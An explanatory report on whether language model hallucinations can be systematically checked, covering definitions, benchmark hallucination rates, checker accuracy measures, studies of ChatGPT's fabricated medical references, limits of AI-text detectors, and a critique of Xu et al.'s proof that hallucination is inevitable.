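# Can hallucinations in the output of large language models be systematically checked?

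## What a hallucination is, and what it would mean to check for one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. To continue a text, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, with further training that shapes the continuations into useful answers. The probabilities reflect how well each token fits the text so far. No step compares the finished sentence with the world, so the same calculation can produce a correct date or an invented one, in the same confident tone. A model with a search engine attached can draw on the documents it retrieves, but it writes about them in the same way.

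A hallucination is language model output that is presented as sound but is either false or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of the test sets that researchers use for hallucination detection, uses much the same definition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) starts from a narrower one, "plausible yet nonfactual content", which, read strictly, leaves out claims that are true but unsupported. A short story that a user asked for contains no hallucinations, even if its events never happened, because it is not presented as fact.

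### False claims and unsupported claims

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a model gives the year as 2015, it has made a factual error, meaning a statement that is wrong about the world, regardless of any source it cites.

Now suppose the model is summarising a news article that reports the 2019 approval but does not name the manufacturer. The summary reads: "According to the article, Merck makes the vaccine." Merck does make it, but the sentence is an unsupported claim because that information is not in the article. A reader who checks the article cannot tell from it whether the added detail is true.

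A summary can also contradict its source. In an example that Cossio uses, the article reports that the FDA approved the vaccine, but the summary says the agency rejected it. A summary can also be faithful to its source and still false, as when it repeats a year that the article got wrong. Belikova and Rykov handle these cases by asking whether a particular body of evidence supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. The evidence is a document for unsupported claims and knowledge of the world at a given time for factual errors. The time matters because "no Ebola vaccine has FDA approval" was true in 2018 and false in 2020. A checker therefore needs a different ground truth (the correct answers used to judge the output) for each kind of fault, and one that is good at finding one kind may be useless for the other.

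A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. It is the extreme case of missing support, though the sentence it is attached to may still be true.

Some writers object to the word "hallucination", which in medicine means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation". The choice somewhat affects what a checker would look for. "Fabrication" draws attention to invented things, such as references that do not exist, and away from real papers that a model describes wrongly. "Confabulation", a term for filling gaps in memory with invented material, describes how a statement arose. A guess that turns out right would still count as confabulation, so a checker would have to know something about how the model produced the text, in addition to what the text says.

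### How often current models hallucinate

Leading models still give many false answers to hard questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, tracks this with a benchmark, or standard test, of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones and revised faulty ones, so earlier scores are not comparable with current ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

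On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, in November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The last figure means that Astra gave a wrong answer, when it could have declined, to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false, because the formula leaves out correct answers. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

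Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly. That leaves 42%, and 11% of that 42% is a little under 5% of all questions. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from which the corresponding figures for other models can be calculated. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated this way.

| Model and effort setting | Correct answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
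|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. The firm does not give an accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in its article, but it ranks Astra second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, which would put Astra's wrong answers between 12% and 21% of all questions.

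A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows the answers. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and Artificial Analysis lists the third-lowest rate, 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. This fits Belikova and Rykov's view that hallucination is a property of a whole configuration (the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit of evaluation) rather than a fixed property of a model.

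Artificial Analysis can calculate all these numbers because it has the answer key. Someone who asks a model a real question usually doesn't have one, and needs another way to find out whether the answer is wrong.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Preventing hallucinations means making them rarer, for example by training a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, or by giving it relevant documents before it answers. Eliminating them means guaranteeing that none occur. Detecting them means deciding which parts of an existing output, if any, are hallucinated. People often confuse these goals, but success or failure at one tells us little about the others. For example, it may be possible to detect hallucinations even if they can't be eliminated.

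People often cite two papers on the subject. Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane tested ChatGPT in 2023 and found that it hallucinates, and Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every model must. Neither result shows whether anyone can find the hallucinations afterwards.

Tools that detect AI-written text estimate whether a machine or a person wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true. Even a perfect tool of this kind would flag an error-free paragraph if a language model wrote it. Of the four aims, only detecting hallucinations in a given output addresses the question of whether someone can systematically check for them.

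### What makes a check systematic

A checker, or detector, is any procedure, automatic or human, that labels an output or a claim as sound or hallucinated. People already do this when they look up what a model tells them. A systematic check would also have to follow a fixed procedure, so that two people who applied it to the same text would reach the same verdict. It would have to work on any output, including output on subjects where nobody has prepared the answers. Its error rates would have to be known, so that users could tell how far to trust a verdict.

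These demands are hard to meet together. A program that searches a library catalogue for every title in a bibliography follows a fixed procedure and has a measurable error rate, but it can check only references. A panel of specialists can check almost anything, but two panels may disagree, and researchers rarely measure how often panels are wrong.

The procedure also has to specify the unit of text it labels. Take the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, which Merck makes, in 2015." A checker that judges whole sentences would label it false. A checker that first splits it into atomic claims, single statements that it can check one at a time, might find three: the FDA approved the vaccine, Merck makes it, and the approval came in 2015. Only the date is wrong, so the text is entirely hallucinated by the first method and one-third hallucinated by the second. As Belikova and Rykov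 point out, results obtained under different ways of splitting are not interchangeable.

### How to measure a checker's accuracy

Suppose someone runs a checker on 1,000 claims, of which 100 are already known to be hallucinated and 900 are known to be sound. The counts are invented.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the claim | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Checker passes the claim | 20 | 810 | 830 |
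| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are hallucinated before any check (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of hallucinations that the checker flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations (80 of 170, or 47%). Because sound items outnumber hallucinated ones nine to one, more than half of this checker's flags are false, even though it catches most hallucinations and wrongly flags only a tenth of sound items.

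Precision therefore depends on where the checker is used. Among answers that were either right or wrong on the Artificial Analysis test, about 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's and about 21% of Claude Opus 5.5's were wrong. If the checker kept its 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate in both settings, roughly a quarter of its alarms would be correct on Argon's answers and two-thirds on Opus's. At a base rate of 1%, only about 7 alarms in 100 would be correct. So preventing hallucinations makes an unchanged checker's alarms less trustworthy, because there are fewer hallucinations left to find. The claims it passes become safer at the same time. In the table, 20 of the 830 passed claims are hallucinated, or 2.4%, compared with 10% before the check.

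Many checkers score how suspect each item looks and flag the items that score above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare such checkers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose that two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound items score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hallucination and a sound item, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a checker with a high AUROC can still have low precision where hallucinations are rare.

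All these measures depend on someone deciding which items are hallucinated, and people do not always agree on that. Belikova and Rykov re-examined 154 model outputs in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They treated one annotator's marks as a checker's output and scored them against the majority view of the remaining annotators, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with 1 as the best score. The same marks averaged 0.29 when the boundaries of the passages had to match exactly and 0.65 when overlapping characters were counted instead.

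Test sets also differ in where their errors come from. Some collect mistakes that models made in ordinary use, some provoke mistakes on purpose, and some contain errors planted by the makers. Belikova and Rykov conclude that a detector's score is specific to the test set used. A checker that catches 90% of planted errors may catch a different share of the errors a model makes unprompted.

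## Alkaissi and McFarlane's test of ChatGPT

The earlier of the two often-cited papers, *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, describes a handful of exchanges that two physicians, Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), had with the chatbot, and what they found when they checked its answers. It has no test set and reports no error rates. The medical journal *Cureus* published it in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Cureus* had invited case reports written with ChatGPT's help, and Alkaissi and McFarlane were already working on two topics that suited a test: how the amino acid homocysteine weakens bone, and whether late-onset Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder, affects the liver.

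### What they asked and what came back

Alkaissi and McFarlane first asked ChatGPT for a short paragraph on how homocysteine causes osteoporosis. ChatGPT gave three mechanisms. It correctly said that homocysteine inhibits osteoblasts, the cells that build bone, and makes osteoclasts, the cells that break it down, too active. It also linked homocysteine to a fault in carboxylation, a chemical change that requires vitamin K and lets the protein osteocalcin bind to bone mineral. According to Alkaissi and McFarlane, homocysteine can reduce the production of osteocalcin but has nothing to do with its carboxylation.

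To check the supposed link, they then asked ChatGPT to explain further and supply references. It listed five papers from the early 2000s, each with a PMID, the number that identifies an entry in PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature. None of the titles existed, and all five PMIDs belonged to unrelated papers. One reference, "Homocysteine and bone metabolism", was supposedly published in an osteoporosis journal in October 2002. Its PMID belongs to a paper on titanium staples in keyhole surgery, published in a urology journal that same month.

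When the physicians asked for references from the last ten years, ChatGPT returned the same list with different years. The PMIDs again belonged to other papers.

Finally, Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for a short essay on liver involvement in late-onset Pompe disease, and it wrote a confident one. They knew of no published report of liver involvement in this form, though it occasionally occurs in the more severe form that begins in infancy.

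### What it took to check each answer

Anyone can check the references, even without knowledge of bones. Typing a PMID into PubMed takes seconds, and searching for the title shows whether the paper exists under another number. Both steps are needed because a wrong number could be a slip in a citation to a real paper. Checking only that the number was valid and from about the right date would not have been enough, since the staples paper's number meets both conditions.

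The vitamin K claim is harder to check because much of it is true. *Osteocalcin Beyond Bone*, a 2026 review, explains that vitamin K carboxylates osteocalcin, and Alkaissi and McFarlane accept that a shortage of the vitamin can contribute to osteoporosis through this process. The error is linking homocysteine to it. A checker that split ChatGPT's paragraph into atomic claims could approve every statement about vitamin K and miss the error, unless it kept the link to homocysteine as a separate claim.

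PubMed has no entry listing the effects that homocysteine does not have. Alkaissi and McFarlane based their verdict on what they call a thorough review of the literature, but none of the four works in their reference list is about bone, so a reader cannot check how they reached it. Another specialist might well agree with them, but specialists disagree on parts of this subject. *Bone Health in Patients with Dyslipidemias*, a 2022 review, describes the same effects on osteoblasts and osteoclasts but calls the data linking homocysteine to osteoporosis inconsistent.

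Nobody could show that the Pompe claim was false. Alkaissi and McFarlane acknowledge that reports might exist in languages other than English, and say they chose the question because they had unpublished data suggesting a possible link. The essay presented the link as established, although they could find no published support for it. In Belikova and Rykov's terms, the evidence left the underlying claim undetermined.

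Later evidence on whether late-onset Pompe disease affects the liver is mixed. In Pompe disease, the body lacks an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar, so glycogen builds up, mainly in muscle. Khazzeka, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Transaminases*, reviewed three patients who had liver biopsies before doctors diagnosed the late-onset form. Two had glycogen in their liver cells, the third had a normal liver, and none had scarring or excess fat. Raised enzymes in their blood had suggested liver trouble but probably came from damaged muscle. The team also cites autopsies that found little glycogen in the liver, and a successful transplant of a liver from a donor with the disease.

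Khazzeka and colleagues conclude that Pompe disease does not involve liver disease, even when there is glycogen in the liver. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what "liver involvement" means. If glycogen in the cells is enough, the claim now has some support, although other conditions can cause the same finding. If the liver must be diseased, the evidence is against the claim. A checker would have to decide what the term means before judging the claim, and a judgment made in 2023 might need revising.

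Alkaissi and McFarlane also found ChatGPT useful for two jobs, turning an author's own bullet-point notes on the literature into coherent prose and helping to sort references. They had a long draft with PMIDs after the sentences. ChatGPT failed when they asked it directly which numbers occurred more than once, but it wrote a short Python program that found all the repeats. An author can check both kinds of result against material they already have, by comparing the prose with the notes and by searching the draft for a number to see whether the program counted it correctly.

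### Why detectors of AI-written text do not find hallucinations

Alkaissi and McFarlane recommend that journals tighten their standards for evaluating manuscripts, require authors to disclose the use of language models, and screen manuscripts with tools that detect AI-written text. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts were identified and 14% of real ones were wrongly flagged.

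Those two figures measure the judgments of people, not software. For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) took 50 recent papers from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write an abstract for each from its title. Four members of the team then judged 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were generated but not which ones. They caught 34 of the 50 generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 originals.

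Gao and colleagues got better results with software, the GPT-2 Output Detector, which scores a text by how likely it is that a machine wrote it. It had an AUROC of 0.94. At the best threshold, it caught 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the originals. The team chose that threshold using the same 100 abstracts, so the last two figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

All of these figures measure success at deciding who wrote an abstract; nobody was asked whether its contents were true. In this experiment the two questions had almost the same answer, because ChatGPT had seen only the titles and so invented its data, while the originals reported actual studies. In ordinary use, the answers can differ. A detector may flag accurate notes that ChatGPT has turned into prose, which is a use Alkaissi and McFarlane suggest, and it will probably miss an invented reference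 that someone copies into a paragraph of their own.

Knowing that ChatGPT wrote a text also doesn't show which of its claims are true. Its homocysteine paragraph contained two correct mechanisms and one false one. Suppose an editor runs the detector on 1,000 ChatGPT abstracts, of which 100 contain hallucinations. If an abstract's style is unrelated to its accuracy, the detector would flag about 86 of the 100 hallucinated abstracts and 774 of the 900 sound ones. Hallucinations would appear in 10% of the flagged abstracts, the same share as in the full set, so the flags wouldn't help the editor find the errors.

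Better detectors do not change this. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran one on submissions to ten cancer journals. It wrongly flagged only 0.22% of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed. In 2024, it found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts. But it could not distinguish text that a model had composed from text that a model had translated or edited, and authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely to use AI. Many of the flagged abstracts may therefore report sound work by people who wanted help with their English.

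Some conference organisers now use detectors much as Alkaissi and McFarlane proposed. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, required submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written. It then checked them with a detector called Pangram. The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, without review, and asked for evidence of how another 123 were written.

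The chairs reasonably argue for this on the grounds that, although authors could use AI responsibly by verifying every line, reviewers cannot see whether they did and so must check the text themselves. On this view, AI authorship is a warning that perhaps nobody has checked the text. Editors could use it to decide which submissions to check first, if AI-written ones contain more errors than others. The chairs did not measure whether they do, and they concede that responsible and irresponsible users are "often indistinguishable".

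Their own tests also show how Pangram could miss an invented reference. They took ten human-written passages of about 100 words and had a model replace part of each. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. The false homocysteine reference, including its PMID, is shorter than 20 words, so it would make up less than 20% of a 100-word passage.

### How much the editorial can establish

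Alkaissi and McFarlane's paper is an editorial based on four main requests to one early model, on two medical topics. Such papers were normal at the time. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Rise of ChatGPT in Medical Research*, from September 2023, found that editorials and letters were the most common type among the 20 most-cited papers on ChatGPT in medicine.

The examples show that ChatGPT invented references and that two specialists noticed, but they cannot show how often it did so. Even if the true rate were 55%, all five references would be invented about one time in twenty, assuming each was independent of the others. References in a single answer probably are not independent, which would make such a run more likely. The Pompe question was also unusual, because the physicians had unpublished data on it but knew of no published report, so the answer is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handled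 routine questions.

The editorial is an early record of physicians checking for hallucinations with some success, though it does not measure that success. No second team repeated the checks, and nobody counted the errors that the physicians missed, so their recall is unknown. The editorial does not show that hallucinations are impossible to check, and Alkaissi and McFarlane do not claim that it does.

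Alkaissi and McFarlane leave at least one of ChatGPT's errors uncorrected. They quote its definition of artificial hallucination, which includes the statement that it "is not common in chatbots" because they typically follow pre-programmed rules. ChatGPT does not work that way, and the two physicians had just watched it hallucinate. Readers cannot tell whether they noticed the error.

### The first counts of fabricated references

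Other researchers soon counted hallucinations instead of reporting anecdotes. The models they tested are long out of date, but their studies show what a more systematic check looks like.

Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, had ChatGPT write 50 medical research proposals and give each reference a DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication online. Five researchers then searched separately for all 178 references in Google and the research indexes PubMed and Scopus. They disagreed on only five references and resolved those by discussion. This is much closer to a fixed procedure on which different people agree than Alkaissi and McFarlane's reading of a paragraph about bone.

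In 69 of the references, the DOI did not exist or belonged to something else. Of those 69 works, 41 were real and 28, or 16% of all the references, could not be found. A checker that tested only the DOI would therefore have had a precision of 41% for fabricated references, and it would have flagged 27% of the real works. Athaluri and colleagues add that a Google search can miss real publications that it does not index or that are behind paywalls, so some of the 28 might exist.

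Walters and Wilder searched more widely in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). In April 2023, they had GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, from Stonehenge to molten salt reactors. They looked for each cited work in several databases and, if it seemed not to exist, checked the relevant journal issue and the publisher's website. They counted a work as real if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched.

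| Type of work cited | Fabricated by GPT-3.5 | Fabricated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |
| All works | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |

Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive mistake, such as a wrong year or page number. If these also count as failures, the share of faulty references rises to about 74% for GPT-3.5 and 38% for GPT-4.

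ChatGPT now fabricates references less often, but it still does so. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, from July 2026, found that 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic topics, or 7%, were fabricated, and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. The topics and prompts differ from those used in 2023, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly.

All of these studies count references, which are the easiest hallucinations to look up. Walters and Wilder did not search systematically for false statements, though a quick reading turned up obvious ones. Five of the 84 "literature reviews" described studies that had never taken place, with invented methods and results. How much a reference check misses may also depend on the prompt. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four newer systems write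 36 academic-style documents. The systems gave more invalid or inconsistent references when the prompts strictly demanded citations. When the prompts did not, unsupported claims were the more common problem, and a reference check would not catch those.

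## Xu et al.'s proof that no model is free of hallucination

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that, under its definitions, no amount of training can produce a language model that never hallucinates. The proof is meant to cover every language model, including those not yet built, but how much of it applies to real models, and to hallucination checkers, depends on those definitions.

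### The set-up

Truth about the real world is hard to define mathematically, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a "formal world", which pairs every possible input (any finite string of text) with exactly one correct output. The ground-truth function, *f*, gives the correct output for each input. For the input "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?", *f* might return "Fish."

A model is also a function, *h*, from text to text. The proof requires only that *h* is computable, meaning that some program, given enough time and memory, would produce its output for any input. Existing models meet this requirement, and so would far more powerful ones.

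Training gives the model correct examples from *f*, one after another, and can use any number of them. The untrained model is h₀, and the model after n examples is hₙ. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one input. It counts as free of hallucination if, at even one stage, its output matches *f*'s on every possible input.

### The diagonal argument

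Take three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth *f* | no | yes | no |

Xu et al. construct *f* by reversing each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold, so yes, no, yes becomes no, yes, no. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1 and model 2 on question 2, so none of the three matches *f*. A fourth model would need a fourth question, and the table can continue without end. Georg Cantor used the same technique in the nineteenth century to prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

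It might seem that training would rescue a model, since the examples come from *f* itself. It doesn't, because any finite number of examples leaves later answers open. Suppose the model receives the questions in order. After n examples it has seen the answers to questions 0 to n − 1. That settles what hₙ will say to question n, but nothing has yet settled the correct answer. So set

f(n) = any answer other than hₙ(n).

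Now hₙ is wrong on question n. Adding the correct answer to the training data produces hₙ₊₁, which is wrong on question n + 1 for the same reason. *f* is computable because a program can find each answer by training the model up to that point, running it on the question, and changing its output.

### The theorems

Theorem 1 covers any collection of models that a program can list one by one. For each such collection, there is a single computable *f* on which every model in it hallucinates at every stage of training. One such collection includes all models that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing models in this group.

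Theorem 2 strengthens "at least one input" to "infinitely many". Its proof defines the correct answer to question n as one that none of the models from 0 to n gives. This is always possible with free text, because there is always another string to choose. Model 0 is then wrong on every question, model 1 on every question from question 1 onwards, and so on.

Theorem 3 extends both results to any single computable model. Theorem 1 cannot cover all computable models at once, because no program can list all of them and nothing else. If one could, the *f* from Theorem 1 would be computable and therefore on the list, so it would have to differ from itself. But Theorem 1 does apply to a list containing only one model, so for each computable model there is some *f* on which it fails.

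It follows that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating (Corollary 1). A model that rereads and corrects its own answers is still one computable function, and so is a group of models that vote, so the corollary applies to both. It implies that these methods cannot eliminate all errors, but it is consistent with a model catching 99 of every 100 of its own mistakes.

### For every model, a different truth

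Theorem 3 states that for every model there is a ground truth *f* on which it fails. A footnote in the paper confirms that *f* differs from model to model, so the theorem does not establish that every model fails on our own ground truth. Similarly, for every move in rock-paper-scissors there is a move that beats it, but a player can't tell from this whether the opponent will play it.

Conversely, for every computable *f* there is a model that never errs, since *f* is itself a computable function and a model can be any such function. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove a more useful result. Given any collection of possible ground truths that a program can list, some model can learn whichever of them is the real one, without error, from a finite number of examples.

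Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version of the theorem by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. That ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that calculated it would be a model with no errors. Their proof doesn't show that the facts people ask chatbots about are also uncomputable.

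Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, on the grounds that the formal world is part of it. This step is weak because, in the formal world they construct for a given model, the correct answer to a question is defined to differ from the model's answer. If the model answers that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, that date may be wrong there only because the model gave it. The theorem proves that a function assigning correct answers in this way exists, but it does not show that the function matches the facts about vaccines.

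Later papers sometimes drop this qualification. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that, however well a model is trained, "there will always exist specific queries on which it hallucinates". It acknowledges in the same passage that the argument depends on a ground truth from outside the set of models, but someone who reads only the conclusion will think it applies to the real world.

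Theorem 3 also doesn't establish how often a model errs. In the table above, each model answers two of the three questions correctly. A model that erred once in every billion questions would still err infinitely many times over an infinite list of questions.

### What counts as a hallucination in the proof

In the proof, any output that differs from *f*'s counts as a hallucination. If the correct output is "2", then "two" is a hallucination. So is an otherwise correct list with one item missing, or a calculation that the model had no time to finish. Not all of these failures are hallucinations in the ordinary sense.

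"I don't know" is also a hallucination under the formal definition, unless *f* returns the same words. Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they let a model decline any number of questions before it answers one. The diagonal argument then applies to the answer it does give. They therefore show that a model that answers questions outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests.

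A model that only repeats passages from an error-free collection of text also makes no errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but it would not be much use either.

### What carries over to checkers

The set-up allows the ground truth *f* to label each claim "true" or "false", so a checker can take the place of the model. For any fixed, computable checker *c* that gives one of these verdicts on every claim, we can define *f* to return the opposite verdict. Then *f* is also computable, and *c* is wrong about every claim. So no such checker is right in every formal world.

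This result is weak because of the world it relies on. A sensible checker would pass "Merck makes an Ebola vaccine or it does not", so the sentence is false in that world, though no real state of affairs could make it false. A checker that reversed all of *c*'s verdicts would be perfect there.

A more realistic example shows which part of the argument is sound. Suppose someone tosses 100 coins in a locked room, and a checker outside has to judge the claim "this coin landed heads" for each. Any pattern of heads and tails is possible, so there is one in which the checker is wrong about all 100. If the checker can see the coins through a camera, however, the verdicts can depend on how the coins land. Nobody can then write down the verdicts first and arrange the coins to contradict them, as the diagonal argument requires.

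A checker that would see the same evidence whether a claim was true or false must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them unless it abstains. A check can therefore work only if the available evidence differs between the two cases. PubMed provides such evidence for a PMID and a title, but Alkaissi and McFarlane found none for their claim about Pompe disease and the liver.

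*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites Xu et al.'s paper, and another based on a related argument, as proof that no computable model can "universally verify truth". That is correct if "universally" means "whatever the truth might be". But readers could easily take it to mean that nobody can verify claims about the actual world, which does not follow from the proof.

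The open problems Xu and colleagues list include how to detect and correct hallucinations using external knowledge and reasoning tools. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) later defined detection formally.

### A limit that holds in the actual world

For some questions, a general checker is impossible even though the true answer is fixed and doesn't depend on the checker. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops running. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, traces this impossibility to results from the 1930s.

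Suppose a checker labels every claim of the form "program p stops when it reads its own text" as true or false. Someone can then write a program, q, that takes the text of any program and runs the checker on the claim about that program. If the checker labels the claim true, q runs forever, and if it labels the claim false, q stops. When q reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker's label says it does, so the checker is wrong about q.

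The checker can avoid this error by abstaining, and Imamura is mainly interested in how much it must then leave unanswered. In a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and others have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement with a proof and "no" to every statement with a disproof, whatever it does with the others. An error-free checker must therefore abstain even on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

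This limit does not apply to weaker systems. For example, a program can settle every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Imamura also stresses that these are worst-case theorems, which give no estimate of how often deployed systems hallucinate. The theorems concern mathematical claims, and a checker of citations or drug approvals would rarely meet anything like q.

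### Models with access to outside knowledge

Xu and colleagues write that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to models that can draw on external knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, because these models receive information about *f* from sources other than training examples. They call external knowledge potentially effective but leave open how well it would work at scale.

The exemption is too broad as stated. A model with a calculator or a code interpreter is still a computable function, because it runs programs to turn input text into output text. If *h* is the whole combination, Theorem 3 gives an *f* on which it fails. Adding a fixed copy of an encyclopedia doesn't change much either, because it holds a finite number of facts, and a ground truth could agree with all of them while contradicting the system's answers to everything else.

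The argument applies unless a tool supplies information about *f* for the question being asked. A live PubMed search does this for references, because its results depend on which papers exist. A second language model judging the first one's answer contributes only what it learned in training.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, try to prove that the exemption holds. They claim that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, offers an "absolute escape" from hallucination. They represent the lookup as an oracle, a device that returns an answer to any question. They then define the truth as whatever the oracle returns and have the model copy it.

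Such a model cannot be wrong, but only because the oracle is defined to be right about everything. A real search engine can return pages that are false or out of date, or miss the relevant one. The model can also misread an accurate page. Shi and colleagues' theorem leaves out all of these errors, which are the ones someone checking a model with search would need to find.

### The list of hallucination-prone problems

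To connect the theorems with practice, Xu and colleagues list problems on which they expect models to hallucinate. Besides two that restate their own theorems, the list contains these:

| Problem | Reason for including it | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List every string of length n made from two letters | There are 2ⁿ strings, so the time needed grows exponentially | None |
| Decide whether a statement of Presburger arithmetic has a proof | The time needed can grow doubly exponentially | None |
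| Subset sum: do some of these whole numbers add up to a given total? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Satisfiability: can this logical formula be true? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Does one formula of propositional logic follow from another? | co-NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Does one formula of first-order logic follow from another? | No program can always decide this | None |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if given suitable evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and co-NP-complete problems are their counterparts for confirming a "no". If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time program could solve all three problems that depend on the extra assumption. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

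Even where these results apply, they guarantee only that a model fails on some instances, which may be very large. They also concern finding an answer, which can be much harder than checking one. For example, it may take a long search to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total, but checking a proposed set only requires adding it up.

Xu and colleagues tested the first problem on five models, including two versions of GPT-4, between December 2023 and May 2024. Each model had three attempts at each length and passed if at least one succeeded. The GPT-4 models listed all the strings of up to six letters made from "a" and "b", but none of the five models managed length seven. That list has 128 strings and 896 characters, far less than the models could write. Exponential growth ensures that a model will fail at some length, but it doesn't explain why they failed at seven. The prompt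 told the models not to answer with a script, although a few lines of code would have produced the list.

Another of their tests shows the gap between theory and practice more clearly. The models saw five examples and then had to return a particular character of a string, such as the fifth. Some model can learn to do this without error, by the theorem in the appendix, but none of the five models tested reliably returned the fifth character when the string had 256 characters or more.

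So models make mistakes even on problems within their computational abilities, and Xu and colleagues list among the limits of their work that it does not account for these hallucinations. The invented references on homocysteine are an example, since matching a PMID to its title takes a single lookup in a table.

### Whether the error rate can be made negligible

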